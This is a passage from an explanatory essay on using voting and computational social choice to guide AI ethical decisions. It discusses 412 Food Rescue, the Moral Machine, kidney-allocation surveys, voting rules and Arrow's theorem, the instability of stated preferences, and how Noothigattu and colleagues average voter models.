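# Voting and Computational Social Choice as a Method for Ethical Decisions by AI

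## The idea of letting people's moral judgements vote

Computational social choice is a branch of computer science that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and how much computation this takes. It grew out of social choice theory, a mathematical field that the Marquis de Condorcet was writing on in 1785. Most modern work in that field goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow's work in 1951. Since about 2016, several researchers have proposed using these methods to decide what an AI system should do when people disagree about what is right. The system's designers would collect people's judgements, train a model of each person's preferences, and use the models' predictions as votes.

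412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, faces a small version of the problem many times a day. When a grocery store calls to donate food that is about to expire, a dispatcher picks a recipient, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and posts the trip on an app, where a volunteer signs up to drive it. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit et al., 2019) describes the tradeoff in the dispatcher's choice. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so the nearest recipient often serves people who need the food less. Sending the food to a needier place means a longer drive and more work for the staff who have to find a driver. On a busy day each dispatcher handled over 100 donations and often chose whatever was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

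The nonprofit wanted software to take over some of this work. Donors, drivers, pantry staff and dispatchers disagree about what the software should prioritise, and no fact about food or roads settles how many extra miles it is worth driving to reach a poorer neighbourhood. Lee and colleagues' solution was to have a model of each affected person vote on every donation.

### Where the proposal came from

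The idea has two usual ancestors, both short position papers, and neither works it out.

In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) considered groups of humans and machines that must make decisions together. They reviewed the main traditions of Western moral philosophy (duties, consequences, virtues) and found none of them ready to program. Even "don't kill" doesn't specify which of a machine's movements would count as killing. The rules people do manage to write down sometimes produce unacceptable outcomes, and sometimes fail to cover a case that nobody foresaw. Greene, Rossi and colleagues looked to voting theory for help and asked whether ethical principles could enter a collective decision as the preferences of a "dummy agent", an extra voter who represents the principles rather than any particular person.

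That falls short of proposing that moral questions be put to a vote. Greene and colleagues warned that a system that only adds up preferences may reach outcomes that follow no ethical principle, and they wanted hard constraints as well. The choice between a constraint and a dummy voter matters quite a lot, because the other voters can outvote a dummy.

The idea of a vote comes from Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, where it appears briefly in a parenthesis. They wrote that a moral AI system need not dictate one true answer where people disagree. Its designers could adopt the values of one person or group, use only the values that everyone shares, or proceed by "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote over the relevant alternatives".

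One reason to use people's votes is that there is no better method to program. AI research has profited from general theories such as expected utility maximisation, which tells a system how to choose in any domain once it has a number for how good each outcome is. Conitzer and colleagues saw no equivalent for morality. A system that considered only outcomes would kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs, which most people consider immoral. People also care about intentions, promises, loyalty and who did what beforehand, and they disagree about which of these matters most. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) called the lack of formally specified ethical principles arguably the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions. Voting doesn't require such principles, because two people can agree on who should get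 the bread without agreeing on why. When people disagree about who should get it, counting their votes still produces a decision.

The other reason, according to Conitzer and colleagues, is that a machine that learns morality from many people's judgements might do better than any individual human, because "idiosyncratic" mistakes cancel out in the aggregate. If one dispatcher irrationally dislikes a certain shelter and another is fond of it, the two biases roughly cancel. This argument was a reply to critics who had objected that a machine that learns from human judgements can never do better than humans.

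This argument requires voters' mistakes to be idiosyncratic. If most voters share a mistake, adding more voters won't remove it. The same paper gives an example of how such mistakes arise, in which two descriptions of the same dilemma can lead people to give consistently different answers. If a questionnaire's wording biases everyone in the same direction, more respondents only make the biased result more certain.

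The two reasons also seem to be in some tension. Baum (2020) points out in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who claims a crowd gives better results needs a standard of "better", and that taking this standard from the crowd would be circular. Yet the first reason for voting was that no agreed standard exists. Both reasons could still hold, since there may be right answers that nobody can write down as a formula, but a designer who relies on errors cancelling has already assumed that moral judgements can be wrong.

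### From a parenthesis to a procedure

Noothigattu and colleagues turned the suggestion into a method with four steps.

1. Collect: human voters look at pairs of options, a few dozen pairs each, and say which option in each pair is better.
2. Learn: an algorithm fits a model to each voter's answers, so that it can predict how that voter would rank options he or she has never seen.
3. Summarise: the designers merge all the individual models into one summary model that stands in for the whole electorate.
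4. Aggregate: when a dilemma arises, the system uses the summary model to work out the voters' preferences over the options at hand, and a voting rule turns these into a decision.

They use the vote only for dilemmas where every technical way of avoiding the choice has failed and the law gives no answer. This partly provides the constraints that Greene and colleagues wanted.

The summarising step is there for speed. Noothigattu and colleagues had 1.3 million voters and a self-driving car with a split second to decide. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) drop the step for food donations, where there are few voters and more time, and have each voter's own model produce a ranking for every decision. They named the general approach virtual democracy. It replaces real votes with predicted ones because people cannot vote every time a supermarket has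 leftover bread. In *Social Choice and AI*, a Harvard lecture, Procaccia (2026) still uses the food rescue case to teach the method, without the summarising step.

Greene and colleagues noted that political elections usually have many voters and few candidates, while AI applications often have few voters and many candidates, each defined by a set of features such as distance, poverty rate and weeks since the last delivery. 412 Food Rescue, for example, has hundreds of possible recipients, and about two dozen voters took part in designing its system. Ranking hundreds of pantries by hand would be impractical, but a person can say which of two is the better choice, and a model can extend those answers to the rest.

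### How to count

Suppose the predictions are perfect. The system then has a preference profile, the list of all voters' rankings of the options (or, if it doesn't matter who holds which ranking, the share of voters holding each one). It still needs a voting rule, a function that takes the profile and returns the winning option or options. Many voting rules exist, and three are enough to show the difficulty.

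Plurality elects the option ranked first on the most ballots and ignores the rest of each ballot. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot and elects the option with the highest total. With *m* options, a first place is worth *m* − 1 points and a last place is worth none. The Copeland rule compares every pair of options by majority vote and elects the option that wins the most of these contests. An option that wins all of its contests is called a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner does not always exist, but when one does, the Copeland rule elects it, because every other option loses at least one contest.

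Suppose nine voters must choose among three recipients. Pantry A is close to the donor, in a well-off district. Pantry B is further away, in a poorer district. Shelter C is the furthest away and serves the poorest clients. Four voters care mainly about distance and rank them A, B, C. Three care mainly about need and rank them C, B, A. The last two like the middle option best but lean towards need, so they rank them B, C, A.

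| Option | First places | Borda points | Head-to-head wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4×2 = 8 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4×1 + 3×1 + 2×2 = 11 | 2 (over A by 5 to 4, over C by 6 to 3) |
| C | 3 | 3×2 + 2×1 = 8 | 1 (over A by 5 to 4) |

Plurality sends the food to A, while Borda and Copeland send it to B. The votes are the same in each case and no model has made a mistake, so the difference comes entirely from how the votes are counted. Plurality's choice is unappealing here because five of the nine voters put A last, and A would lose a head-to-head vote against either of the other options. A defender of plurality can still correctly say that more voters consider A the right answer than consider any other option the right answer.

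Copeland and Borda can elect different recipients, so the case does not simply show that plurality is a bad rule and the other two are good ones. In a smaller electorate, three voters rank the recipients A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A majority of three to two prefers A to B, and the same majority prefers A to C, so A is the Condorcet winner and Copeland elects it. Under Borda, A gets 3×2 = 6 points and B gets 3×1 + 2×2 = 7, so B wins.

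Most of the voters think A is the better choice, but two of the five think it is the worst thing the system could do, and nobody puts B last. People will lean towards Borda if they think a collective moral decision should be one that everybody can live with, but not if they think three people's moral judgements should outweigh two people's. This is a familiar kind of moral disagreement that arithmetic cannot settle.

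The Borda result also depends on where voters rank C, even though C has no chance of winning. B wins only because the two minority voters place C between B and A, which doubles the lead they give B over A. If those two voters ranked C last instead, every voter's preference between A and B would be unchanged, but A would win with 8 points to B's 7.

Noothigattu and colleagues worry about a similar effect, in which options disappear. Suppose half the voters rank five options *x, u, v, y, w* and the other half rank them *y, w, x, u, v*. Borda elects *x*. If *u* and *v* become unavailable, for example because two pantries close for the afternoon, the same voters with unchanged rankings elect *y*. The Copeland rule also switches from *x* to *y*. A system that repeatedly decides over changing sets of options could therefore make what they call "glaringly inconsistent choices", although they prove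 that neither rule does this with the kind of preference model they use.

### Cycles, and Arrow's theorem

Going back from scores to majority contests does not solve these problems. Condorcet's three-voter example, published in 1785 and set out in a table by Baum, shows why. Voter X ranks the options A, B, C, voter Y ranks them B, C, A, and voter Z ranks them C, A, B. X and Z prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. X and Y prefer B to C, so B beats C. Y and Z prefer C to A, so C beats A.

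Each voter's ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, and plurality, Borda and Copeland all produce a three-way tie. If the contests are held one after another, the result depends on their order, so whoever sets the order can choose the recipient. If A meets B first and the winner meets C, C wins. If B meets C first, A wins, and if A meets C first, B wins.

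Arrow proved that no cleverer rule gets out of this entirely. His theorem concerns procedures that return a full ranking of the options for the group, and it asks for certain axioms, which are properties one may demand of a voting rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* gives four of them:

- Unrestricted Domain: the procedure must handle any coherent rankings the voters happen to have.
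- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers one option to another, so must the group.
- Non-Dictatorship: there is no single voter whose strict preferences the group always follows.
- Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives: the group's comparison of two options depends only on how the voters compare those two.

The fifth condition, which an archived edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists as Social Ordering, is that the result must always be an ordering of the options, never a cycle. Arrow's theorem states that no procedure satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters greater than one.

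The theorem therefore rules out any procedure that has all these properties for every possible profile. It does not rule out voting or imply that every rule is equally bad. Each rule lacks at least one of the properties, and we can identify which. Pairwise majority voting violates Social Ordering, as the cycle shows. Borda violates Independence, as the five-voter example showed when two voters moved C. Plurality also violates Independence. In the nine-voter election, if the three voters who rank C first swap it with B, B overtakes A in first places, although no voter has changed their ranking of A relative to B. Copeland violates Independence too. In Condorcet's cycle, if Z moves C from the top of the ballot to the bottom, Copeland ranks A above B instead of tying them, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

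There are ways around Arrow's theorem, and a designer may well be able to use one. The theorem does not apply when there are only two options, such as a car that can only swerve or stay its course, and simple majority voting then meets every condition. Majority voting can also work with more options if voters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting then never produces a cycle. The nine voters above have single-peaked preferences. Their options run from near-and-comfortable to far-and-poor, and B, the favourite of the voter in the middle, wins every contest. Condorcet's three voters do not have such preferences, as Morreau (2014) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. With three options on a line, no voter with single-peaked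 preferences ranks the middle one last, but in Condorcet's example every option is some voter's last choice.

Not all real moral disagreements will be this tidy. A disagreement over how to weigh distance against need might be. But Lee and colleagues asked participants to weigh eight factors, including the size of the recipient organisation and how recently it had last received a donation. When people weigh eight factors differently, there is no particular reason to expect their views to fall along a single line.

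A third approach is to record how strongly people feel as well as how they rank the options. If X and Y only slightly prefer B to C while Z cares a great deal about C, C may be the best choice for the group. Baum accepts this but lists several difficulties. The designers must measure the intensity of people's preferences and compare it from one person to another. Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade off. If one person thinks excessive pollution is absolutely forbidden and another thinks it is absolutely forbidden to restrict how anyone drives, the system must give infinite weight to two conflicting values, and capping those weights would misrepresent what both people believe.

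### Someone has to pick the rule

So the method depends on a choice of voting rule, which the voters have not made. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that no voting rule is perfect and that the right one depends on the context. In their context, the votes are predictions, some of them wrong, so they favour rules whose results survive such errors. Lee and colleagues chose Borda for that robustness and for its simplicity. These are respectable engineering reasons, but anyone who adopts Borda for them also accepts its result in the five-voter election, where the food goes to B against the wishes of three of the five voters. Neither robustness nor simplicity has any bearing on whether that result is fair.

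Baum concludes that society has many aggregate ethical views, one for each way of combining opinions, rather than a single one for a machine to discover. Designers who turn to voting to avoid imposing their own ethics therefore end up imposing some anyway. They must also decide whose views count and how to measure them. They cannot "let the AI figure it out" or leave these choices to the voters, because a vote on the voting rule would need a rule of its own.

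The regress is real, but how much it matters depends on how often the rules disagree. In many profiles, one option wins under every rule in common use, so the designer's choice of rule doesn't affect the outcome. A designer who picks Borda over Copeland therefore has much less influence over where the next load of bread goes than one who writes "always choose the nearest pantry" into the code. A designer can also fix the rule before anyone knows which pantry will gain from it. And since the votes are computer predictions, the system can easily count the same ballots under several rules and send the cases where the winners differ to a human dispatcher.

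## Who is asked, and what they are asked

All the elections above started from finished ballots. Someone first has to find voters, write the questions and decide which answers to allow, and these decisions can change the outcome as much as the voting rule can.

### The Moral Machine

The largest set of such answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up to study moral judgements about self-driving cars. Visitors see a car that cannot avoid killing someone and choose between two outcomes. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, the car can stay on course and hit a wall, killing its three passengers, one of them a young girl. Or it can swerve and kill a male athlete and his dog, who are crossing on a red light. Each session has 13 dilemmas.

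In a vote, each outcome is a list of 22 features. One records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and another whether they are crossing legally. The other 20 count the victims of each character type, such as pregnant women, athletes or dogs.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists the nine preferences they found in order of strength. The strongest was for sparing humans over animals, followed by more lives over fewer and the young over the elderly. These were followed by preferences for sparing people who obey the law, people of high social status, people of a healthy weight, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. The weakest was for letting the car continue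 rather than swerve.

People across the world shared these preferences, but not to the same degree. Awad and colleagues identified a Western cluster of countries (broadly North America, Europe and the Commonwealth), an Eastern one (broadly Asia) and a Southern one (broadly Central and South America, plus territories once under French leadership). A strong preference for saving the larger group was far more common in the Western cluster than in the other two. These differences in strength matter when preferences conflict. If a car must hit either one child or two old people, the decision depends on how much youth and numbers each count, even if everyone agrees that both do. A worldwide electorate and a national one could therefore decide the same case differently.

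Later work supports the general pattern, at least for numbers of lives. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. They again found a shared pattern whose strength varied by country. Those dilemmas don't test the more awkward preferences, such as the one for sparing high-status people. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies modelled on the Moral Machine, with over 12,000 decisions from people in the US and Denmark. The studies examine how respondents' perspective and way of making the decision affect their answers, influences described in the title as biases.

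The visitors to the website also selected themselves. Forty million decisions make random error very small, but they don't correct for the differences between people who chose to play an online game about car crashes and the rest of the population. According to MIT News, 130 countries supplied at least 100 responses each, which leaves about a hundred countries and territories with fewer. A later section discusses whether any of these visitors had a right to vote on the matter.

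Each person also supplied little data. Noothigattu and colleagues had 18,254,285 comparisons from their 1.3 million voters, an average of 14 each, although their method calls for a few dozen. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, a later analysis, needed a complete moral profile of each respondent, so it dropped everyone who had skipped a dilemma or answered more than once, leaving 51,122 people.

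### Features come before votes

A model can learn how much voters care about a feature only if that feature varies in the questions. The designers therefore have to choose the features before anyone votes, and voters who care about something else cannot express that in their answers.

Adding a feature can also do harm. The Moral Machine's designers included executives, homeless people and overweight people in its dilemmas, so visitors had to choose among them, and the data contained preferences about status and weight. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* left out status, gender and fitness because the moral theories it examined do not treat people differently on those grounds. *How does the method change what we measure?* notes that an ethics commission of the German transport ministry ruled out considering individual characteristics in such dilemmas. Four of the Moral Machine's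 nine preferences (for the young, the high-status, the healthy-weight and women) seem to conflict with that rule. A designer who agrees with the commission can leave those features out, but voters then have no say in whether they should count.

Surveys about kidney transplants show how much the choice can vary even within one line of research. In these surveys, participants see two hypothetical patients and decide who should get the only available kidney. Four of the surveys, run by overlapping teams, describe the patients in four different ways:

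- McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave age, drinking and number of young dependants.
- Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two studies. One gave the decades of life a transplant would add, child dependants, drinking and serious crimes.
- The other gave years of life added, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity.
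- Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, gave eight features, including violent crimes and the chance that the patient's body rejects the kidney.

In two of these four surveys, respondents can count a criminal record against a patient who needs a kidney, while the other two leave criminal records out. None of the lists of patient features is unreasonable. The last survey's list is based on transplant practice and on earlier studies of what people consider relevant, which is probably the best one can do, though someone still has to decide which features to leave out.

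People who agree on which features matter may still disagree about how each one counts. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation and asked them to explain their choices. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other non-linear rules. For instance, someone might ignore a patient's drinking up to a certain level and count it against the patient above that. A model that multiplies the number of drinks by a fixed weight cannot represent this. The participants also simplified in different ways, such as dropping some features or giving each patient points for favourable ones. Twenty interviews cannot establish how common each habit is, but they show that two people can give the same answer for quite different reasons.

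### When the honest answer is "neither"

Most of these surveys force a choice between two options. McElfresh and colleagues tested the effect of adding a third option by putting 15 kidney questions to two groups. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin". The table counts votes for the patient the majority favoured, who was the same in both groups for every question.

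| Questions | Group | Majority's patient | Other patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| All 15 | Coin allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| The tenth | Forced to choose | 54 | 6 | not offered |
| The tenth | Coin allowed | 22 | 5 | 35 |

On the tenth question, the group that had to choose split nine to one, but more than half of the group that could leave the decision to a coin flip preferred to do so. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar case in which two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants who are forced to choose overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. A system that learned only from the forced answers would consistently deny the heavier drinker a kidney because of one extra drink a week.

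McElfresh and colleagues found that neither ignoring the coin-flippers nor splitting each of their votes equally between the two patients explained the forced group's choices. The majority's patient gets 89% of the votes if the coin-flippers are ignored and 77% if their votes are split, but got 83% in the forced group. If the two groups were otherwise alike, roughly seven in ten of the undecided would have chosen the majority's patient when forced to choose. They had a leaning, but didn't consider it strong enough to decide who gets a kidney.

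With two options, ignoring undecided voters always produces the same winner as splitting their votes evenly, because neither changes the margin. Forcing people to choose can change the winner. McElfresh and colleagues give an invented example in which X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone must choose, but Y leads by 5 to 4, with seven undecided, when the same voters may abstain. The winner didn't change in any of their 15 real questions. So far, the evidence shows that forced choice exaggerates majorities, but not that it reverses them.

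A coin flip means different things to different people. The usual assumption is that people flip when the options are about equally good. To model this, suppose a voter assigns patients *i* and *j* the values *u(i)* and *u(j)*. Choosing *i* then has a score of *u(i)* − *u(j)*, choosing *j* has a score of *u(j)* − *u(i)*, and flipping a coin has a fixed score λ. The model adds random noise to each score, and the voter gives the answer with the highest total. If the two patients' values are close, the voter is likely to flip. McElfresh and colleagues compared this model with others in which people flip when both patients have a strong claim, when both have a weak one, when the difference between them is large, or when neither is better on every feature.

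The researchers used a second survey of 40 questions per person, with 20 answers to fit the models and 20 to test them. Among the 106 participants who used the coin at least once, the usual assumption gave the best predictions for 29. The model in which both patients have a strong claim did best for 22, and a neural network, which doesn't explain why people flip, did best for 30. With so few answers per person, the best model for any one individual is uncertain. Even so, it would be rash to read every coin flip as a judgment that the two patients are equal.

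One argument for making people choose anyway is that the kidney has to go to somebody. Psychologists have also found that people in moral situations often want someone or something else to take responsibility, so some who opt for a coin flip may be avoiding the question. But a forced answer shows only which way the voter leans under pressure, and it is a mistake to report it as the voter's moral judgement.

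### Objecting to the options

Some voters have a clear preference but reject both options. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that participants in other surveys wanted a self-driving car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this led to the best outcome. The Moral Machine offered only swerving or continuing, and the preference for continuing was the weakest of the nine preferences it measured. The comparison is imperfect, since a car that could stop would not face the Moral Machine's dilemmas, but it suggests that people care about a predictable default that the two-option format does not let them choose.

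Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, make the general version of this complaint, using school places in San Francisco as their example. From 2011 the school district asked families to rank schools, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy the rankings as far as space allowed. Families could choose among 72 elementary schools, but a family without a car could not use a distant school that had no bus route. An advisory council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, so that their children would not have to leave to get a decent education. No ranking of the 72 schools could express that demand. By 2018 the system had made segregation worse, and the district's board voted to replace it.

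A ranking also leaves out reasons. A family that ranks a school low because there is no bus looks the same as one that thinks the teaching is bad, although the district could fix the first problem by adding a bus. Robertson and Salehi found that forming the rankings took a lot of work, which favoured parents with time to tour schools and well-informed friends to consult.

Self-interest plays a smaller part in the kidney surveys, where participants judge between strangers, than it did for the parents, who were choosing for their own children. But moral voting also limits people to a fixed list of options. A volunteer at 412 Food Rescue who thinks the real problem is a shortage of drivers can't say so by comparing pantries. Robertson and Salehi would keep preference surveys, which they consider useful where participants have roughly equal power and resources. They suggest also asking people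 to weigh factors such as distance directly, letting them comment on the system's settings, and holding public discussions. These would bring in more of what people think, but someone would still have to turn a discussion into options before people could vote on it.

### Asking the same question again

Even a voter who is happy with the options may answer the same question differently a week later. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by questioning the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make the repeats hard to recognise. They analysed only the people who had answered at least 300 questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

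On pairs where almost everyone agreed, people were about 99% consistent with themselves. On the three controversial pairs of the second study, they departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14% of the time, and only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on every repeated pair. The "usual answer" is whichever one the person gave more often, so the highest possible rate of departure is 50%, and 14% is more than a quarter of that maximum.

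In one of these pairs, patient A was underweight, would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B was obese, would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependants, had waited three years and could work twice as many hours. Respondents chose A in 53% of their answers. Boerstler and colleagues point out that, with that much wavering, it is hard to be sure the group favours A at all.

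Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Of 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. Six comparisons again recurred, this time twice in each session. On average, people changed their answer to the same question 6 to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient, and less consistent when the features conflicted. Those who stayed were probably more conscientious than those who left, so the general public may be less consistent than these participants.

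In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, the best predictor of inconsistent answers was how close the two patients were by the participant's own standards, which the researchers estimated from all of that person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. This makes it harder to build a model, because close cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line. Haste doesn't explain the inconsistency, since people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for the pair above. Accidental clicks can't explain much of it either, because a window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

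Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed nearly as often, on 73%. Part of the disagreement comes from the fitting, because models of an imaginary participant who always followed a fixed rule still agreed on only 89%.

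Both projects asked laypeople with nothing at stake, and neither lasted longer than about two weeks. Doctors or patients might give more consistent answers, and anyone's answers might change more over a year.

### What an unstable answer is worth as a vote

Whether instability matters for a vote depends on its cause. Suppose first that voters have settled views but sometimes misreport them at random. If a share *q* of voters really prefers A, and each voter errs with probability *e*, then A's expected share of the vote is ½ + (1 − 2*e*)(*q* − ½). With *q* at 60% and *e* at 14%, A gets about 57%. The margin shrinks but the winner stays the same, and with enough voters the result is reliable.

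That reassurance depends on both sides making errors at the same rate. Suppose 52 voters prefer A and 48 prefer B, and A's supporters err 10% of the time while B's never do. A can then expect 46.8 votes and B 53.2, so the minority wins. Unequal error rates are plausible, because Keswani and colleagues found that people who took more features into account were less consistent. A voter who balances eight considerations would then have less influence than one who only looks at the number of children. Asking each person several times and counting their most common answer, or fitting a model to many answers, can reduce some of the errors.

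Neither remedy works when people change their minds. If someone sincerely favoured A on Monday and sincerely favours B on Friday, averaging the two produces a view that the person never held. In the interview study, four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during a single conversation. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) quotes a practitioner who, while building a system to allocate resources, saw a survey change the views it was supposed to measure. People might start out caring only about resources near them, and then, as the comparisons made them think about poverty and income, wonder whether they should care about those too.

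It seems natural to count only the latest answer in such cases, since it reflects more thought. It may also reflect more fatigue. Keswani and colleagues divided their 404 participants into four groups, according to how stable their answers were and how stable the models fitted to each session were:

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people, who relied more and more on their most important feature | 49 people, who started with more features but also narrowed them down |
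| Unstable answers | 55 people, who used many features throughout and changed their approach little | 153 people, who used many features and kept changing the weight of each |

The researchers split the participants at the median on each measure, so about half had to count as unstable, and we can learn little from the group sizes about how many people are unstable in any absolute sense. People in the top row, who came to rely on fewer features, may have worked out what they care about, in which case their later answers should count, or they may just have been tired, in which case the earlier ones should. Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers cannot tell which from records of choices alone, and need to ask people for their reasons. A designer could also show voters their own conflicting answers and let them decide which should count.

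When the conflict is within one person, there may be no settled view to recover. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as having several priorities, each with its own authority. If people are asked whether a runaway trolley should spare a thousand strangers or their own mother, the priority to save the most lives may conflict with the priority to protect family, and they may have no way to resolve the conflict. When they are asked whether it should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag, no priority applies. People forced to answer might choose arbitrarily in both cases, and the recorded answers would look the same.

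Counting an arbitrary choice does no harm when a voter is indifferent, since either result is acceptable to them. A conflicted voter may find neither result acceptable, and asking again will not produce an answer. It is more honest to record an abstention for that voter than an arbitrary choice. If many voters are conflicted, that is some reason to pass the case to a human who can look for another option.

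Letting people say that they can't decide may also reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. It did so considerably in Flanigan and Si's simulations, even when "can't decide" could mean either conflict or indifference. It is not yet known whether real people would use the option as informatively as simulated ones, since some may choose it to avoid responsibility.

Flanigan and Si raise a further problem, which changing the answer buttons would not fix, that some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions. For example, a voter may want harm not to fall disproportionately on one group, and what that requires in one case depends on what the system does in all the others. They prove that answers to single comparisons reveal nothing about the strongest priorities of this kind, however many comparisons people answer. In the food rescue case, a volunteer who wants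 every neighbourhood to get its fair share over the month cannot say which of two pantries should get tonight's bread without knowing where the rest of the month's bread went. Lee and colleagues' list of features included how recently each recipient had received a donation, which supplies a little of that history. Designers can address the problem in this way for any priority they think of in advance. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities in their own words and using those statements to interpret the comparisons.

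## How the Moral Machine voting system reaches a decision

Noothigattu and colleagues built a working system from the Moral Machine answers. It represents each of the 1.3 million voters by a list of numbers, averages the lists, and uses the average to score the outcomes open to the car. The car picks the outcome with the highest score. The system does not count ballots when it makes this decision, and much of the paper is a proof that counting them would give the same result. The proof is sound, but it applies to an electorate that the averaging has already greatly simplified.

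### Fitting a model to each voter

The system describes an outcome by a vector *x*, a list with one number for each feature. The 23 features are the 22 from the Moral Machine's dilemmas plus the total number of victims. Each voter has a vector β with one weight per feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives β·*x*, the outcome's average score for that voter. The features describe who would die, so a voter who wants to protect girls has a negative weight on the number of girls.

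Because people's answers vary, Noothigattu and colleagues use a random utility model, in which an outcome's score is its average plus random noise, and the voter picks whichever outcome scores higher at that moment. In the version they chose, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the noise follows a bell curve with variance ½ and is independent for each outcome. The difference between two such noises has variance 1, so the chance that a voter chooses *x* over *z* is

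P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(β·(*x* − *z*)).

Here Φ(*t*) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *t*. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

Suppose a voter has a weight of −0.5 for each person killed and −0.1 for each dog. If the car stays on course and kills three people, the average score is −1.5. If it swerves and kills one person and a dog, the average score is −0.6. The difference is 0.9, and Φ(0.9) is about 0.82, so this voter would tell the car to swerve about 82% of the time.

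The algorithm estimates the unknown weights from the voter's answers by maximum likelihood. For any candidate β, the probability of those answers under the model is the product of Φ(β·(*X* − *Z*)) over all the questions, where *X* is the chosen outcome and *Z* the rejected one. The algorithm searches for the β that makes this product largest. The logarithm of the product is a concave function of β, so the search can't get stuck at a lower peak. This makes the calculation fast enough to repeat 1.3 million times.

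A weighted sum limits the moral judgements the model can represent. The third victim of a given type counts as much as the first, and crossing on a red light changes the score by the same amount whoever is crossing, so the model cannot represent a voter who would hold a red light against an adult but not against a child. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), which models the Moral Machine dilemmas that have pedestrians on both sides, includes a comparison model with interactions between two or three features at a time. An interaction between age and crossing illegally could represent such a voter. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that richer models are possible, but these would need new methods for fitting and averaging.

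### From 1.3 million models to one

With a fitted model for every voter, the designers could in principle hold a proper election for each dilemma. They would estimate how likely each voter is to hold each possible ranking of the options, then average these probabilities over all voters. Noothigattu and colleagues call the result the mean profile. It gives every voter equal importance, and they treat it as the ideal.

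A car has no time for this. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and the Thurstone-Mosteller model has no simple formula for the probability of even one of them. So the designers prepare a summary model in advance. It has the same form as a single voter's model, and its weight vector β̄ is the average of all the voters' vectors:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N.

Noothigattu and colleagues justify averaging the voters' weights by proving that, for any outcome, this gives a summary model whose score is as close as possible to the average of the voters' noisy scores. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

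The proof concerns average scores, whereas the ideal was an average of rankings. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they use scores as a proxy because they found no direct way to match the rankings. The difference matters when voters disagree, because averaging scores keeps the average opinion but discards the spread around it. An electorate in which everyone is nearly indifferent about age can have the same β̄ as one in which two camps hold firm and opposite views about it.

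The summary model still produces a preference profile because its scores contain random noise. If β̄·(*x* − *z*) is 1, the model implies that 84% of voters prefer *x* to *z*. The other 16% comes from the noise, which would be there even if all 1.3 million voters had identical weights, so it does not correspond to any group of people who disagree.

### Why the voting rule stops mattering

The system now needs a voting rule to apply to the summary model's profile, and in the first section different rules elected different pantries from the same ballots. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this cannot happen here. Their theorem covers every rule that satisfies three axioms:

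- Anonymity: the result depends only on what share of voters holds each ranking.
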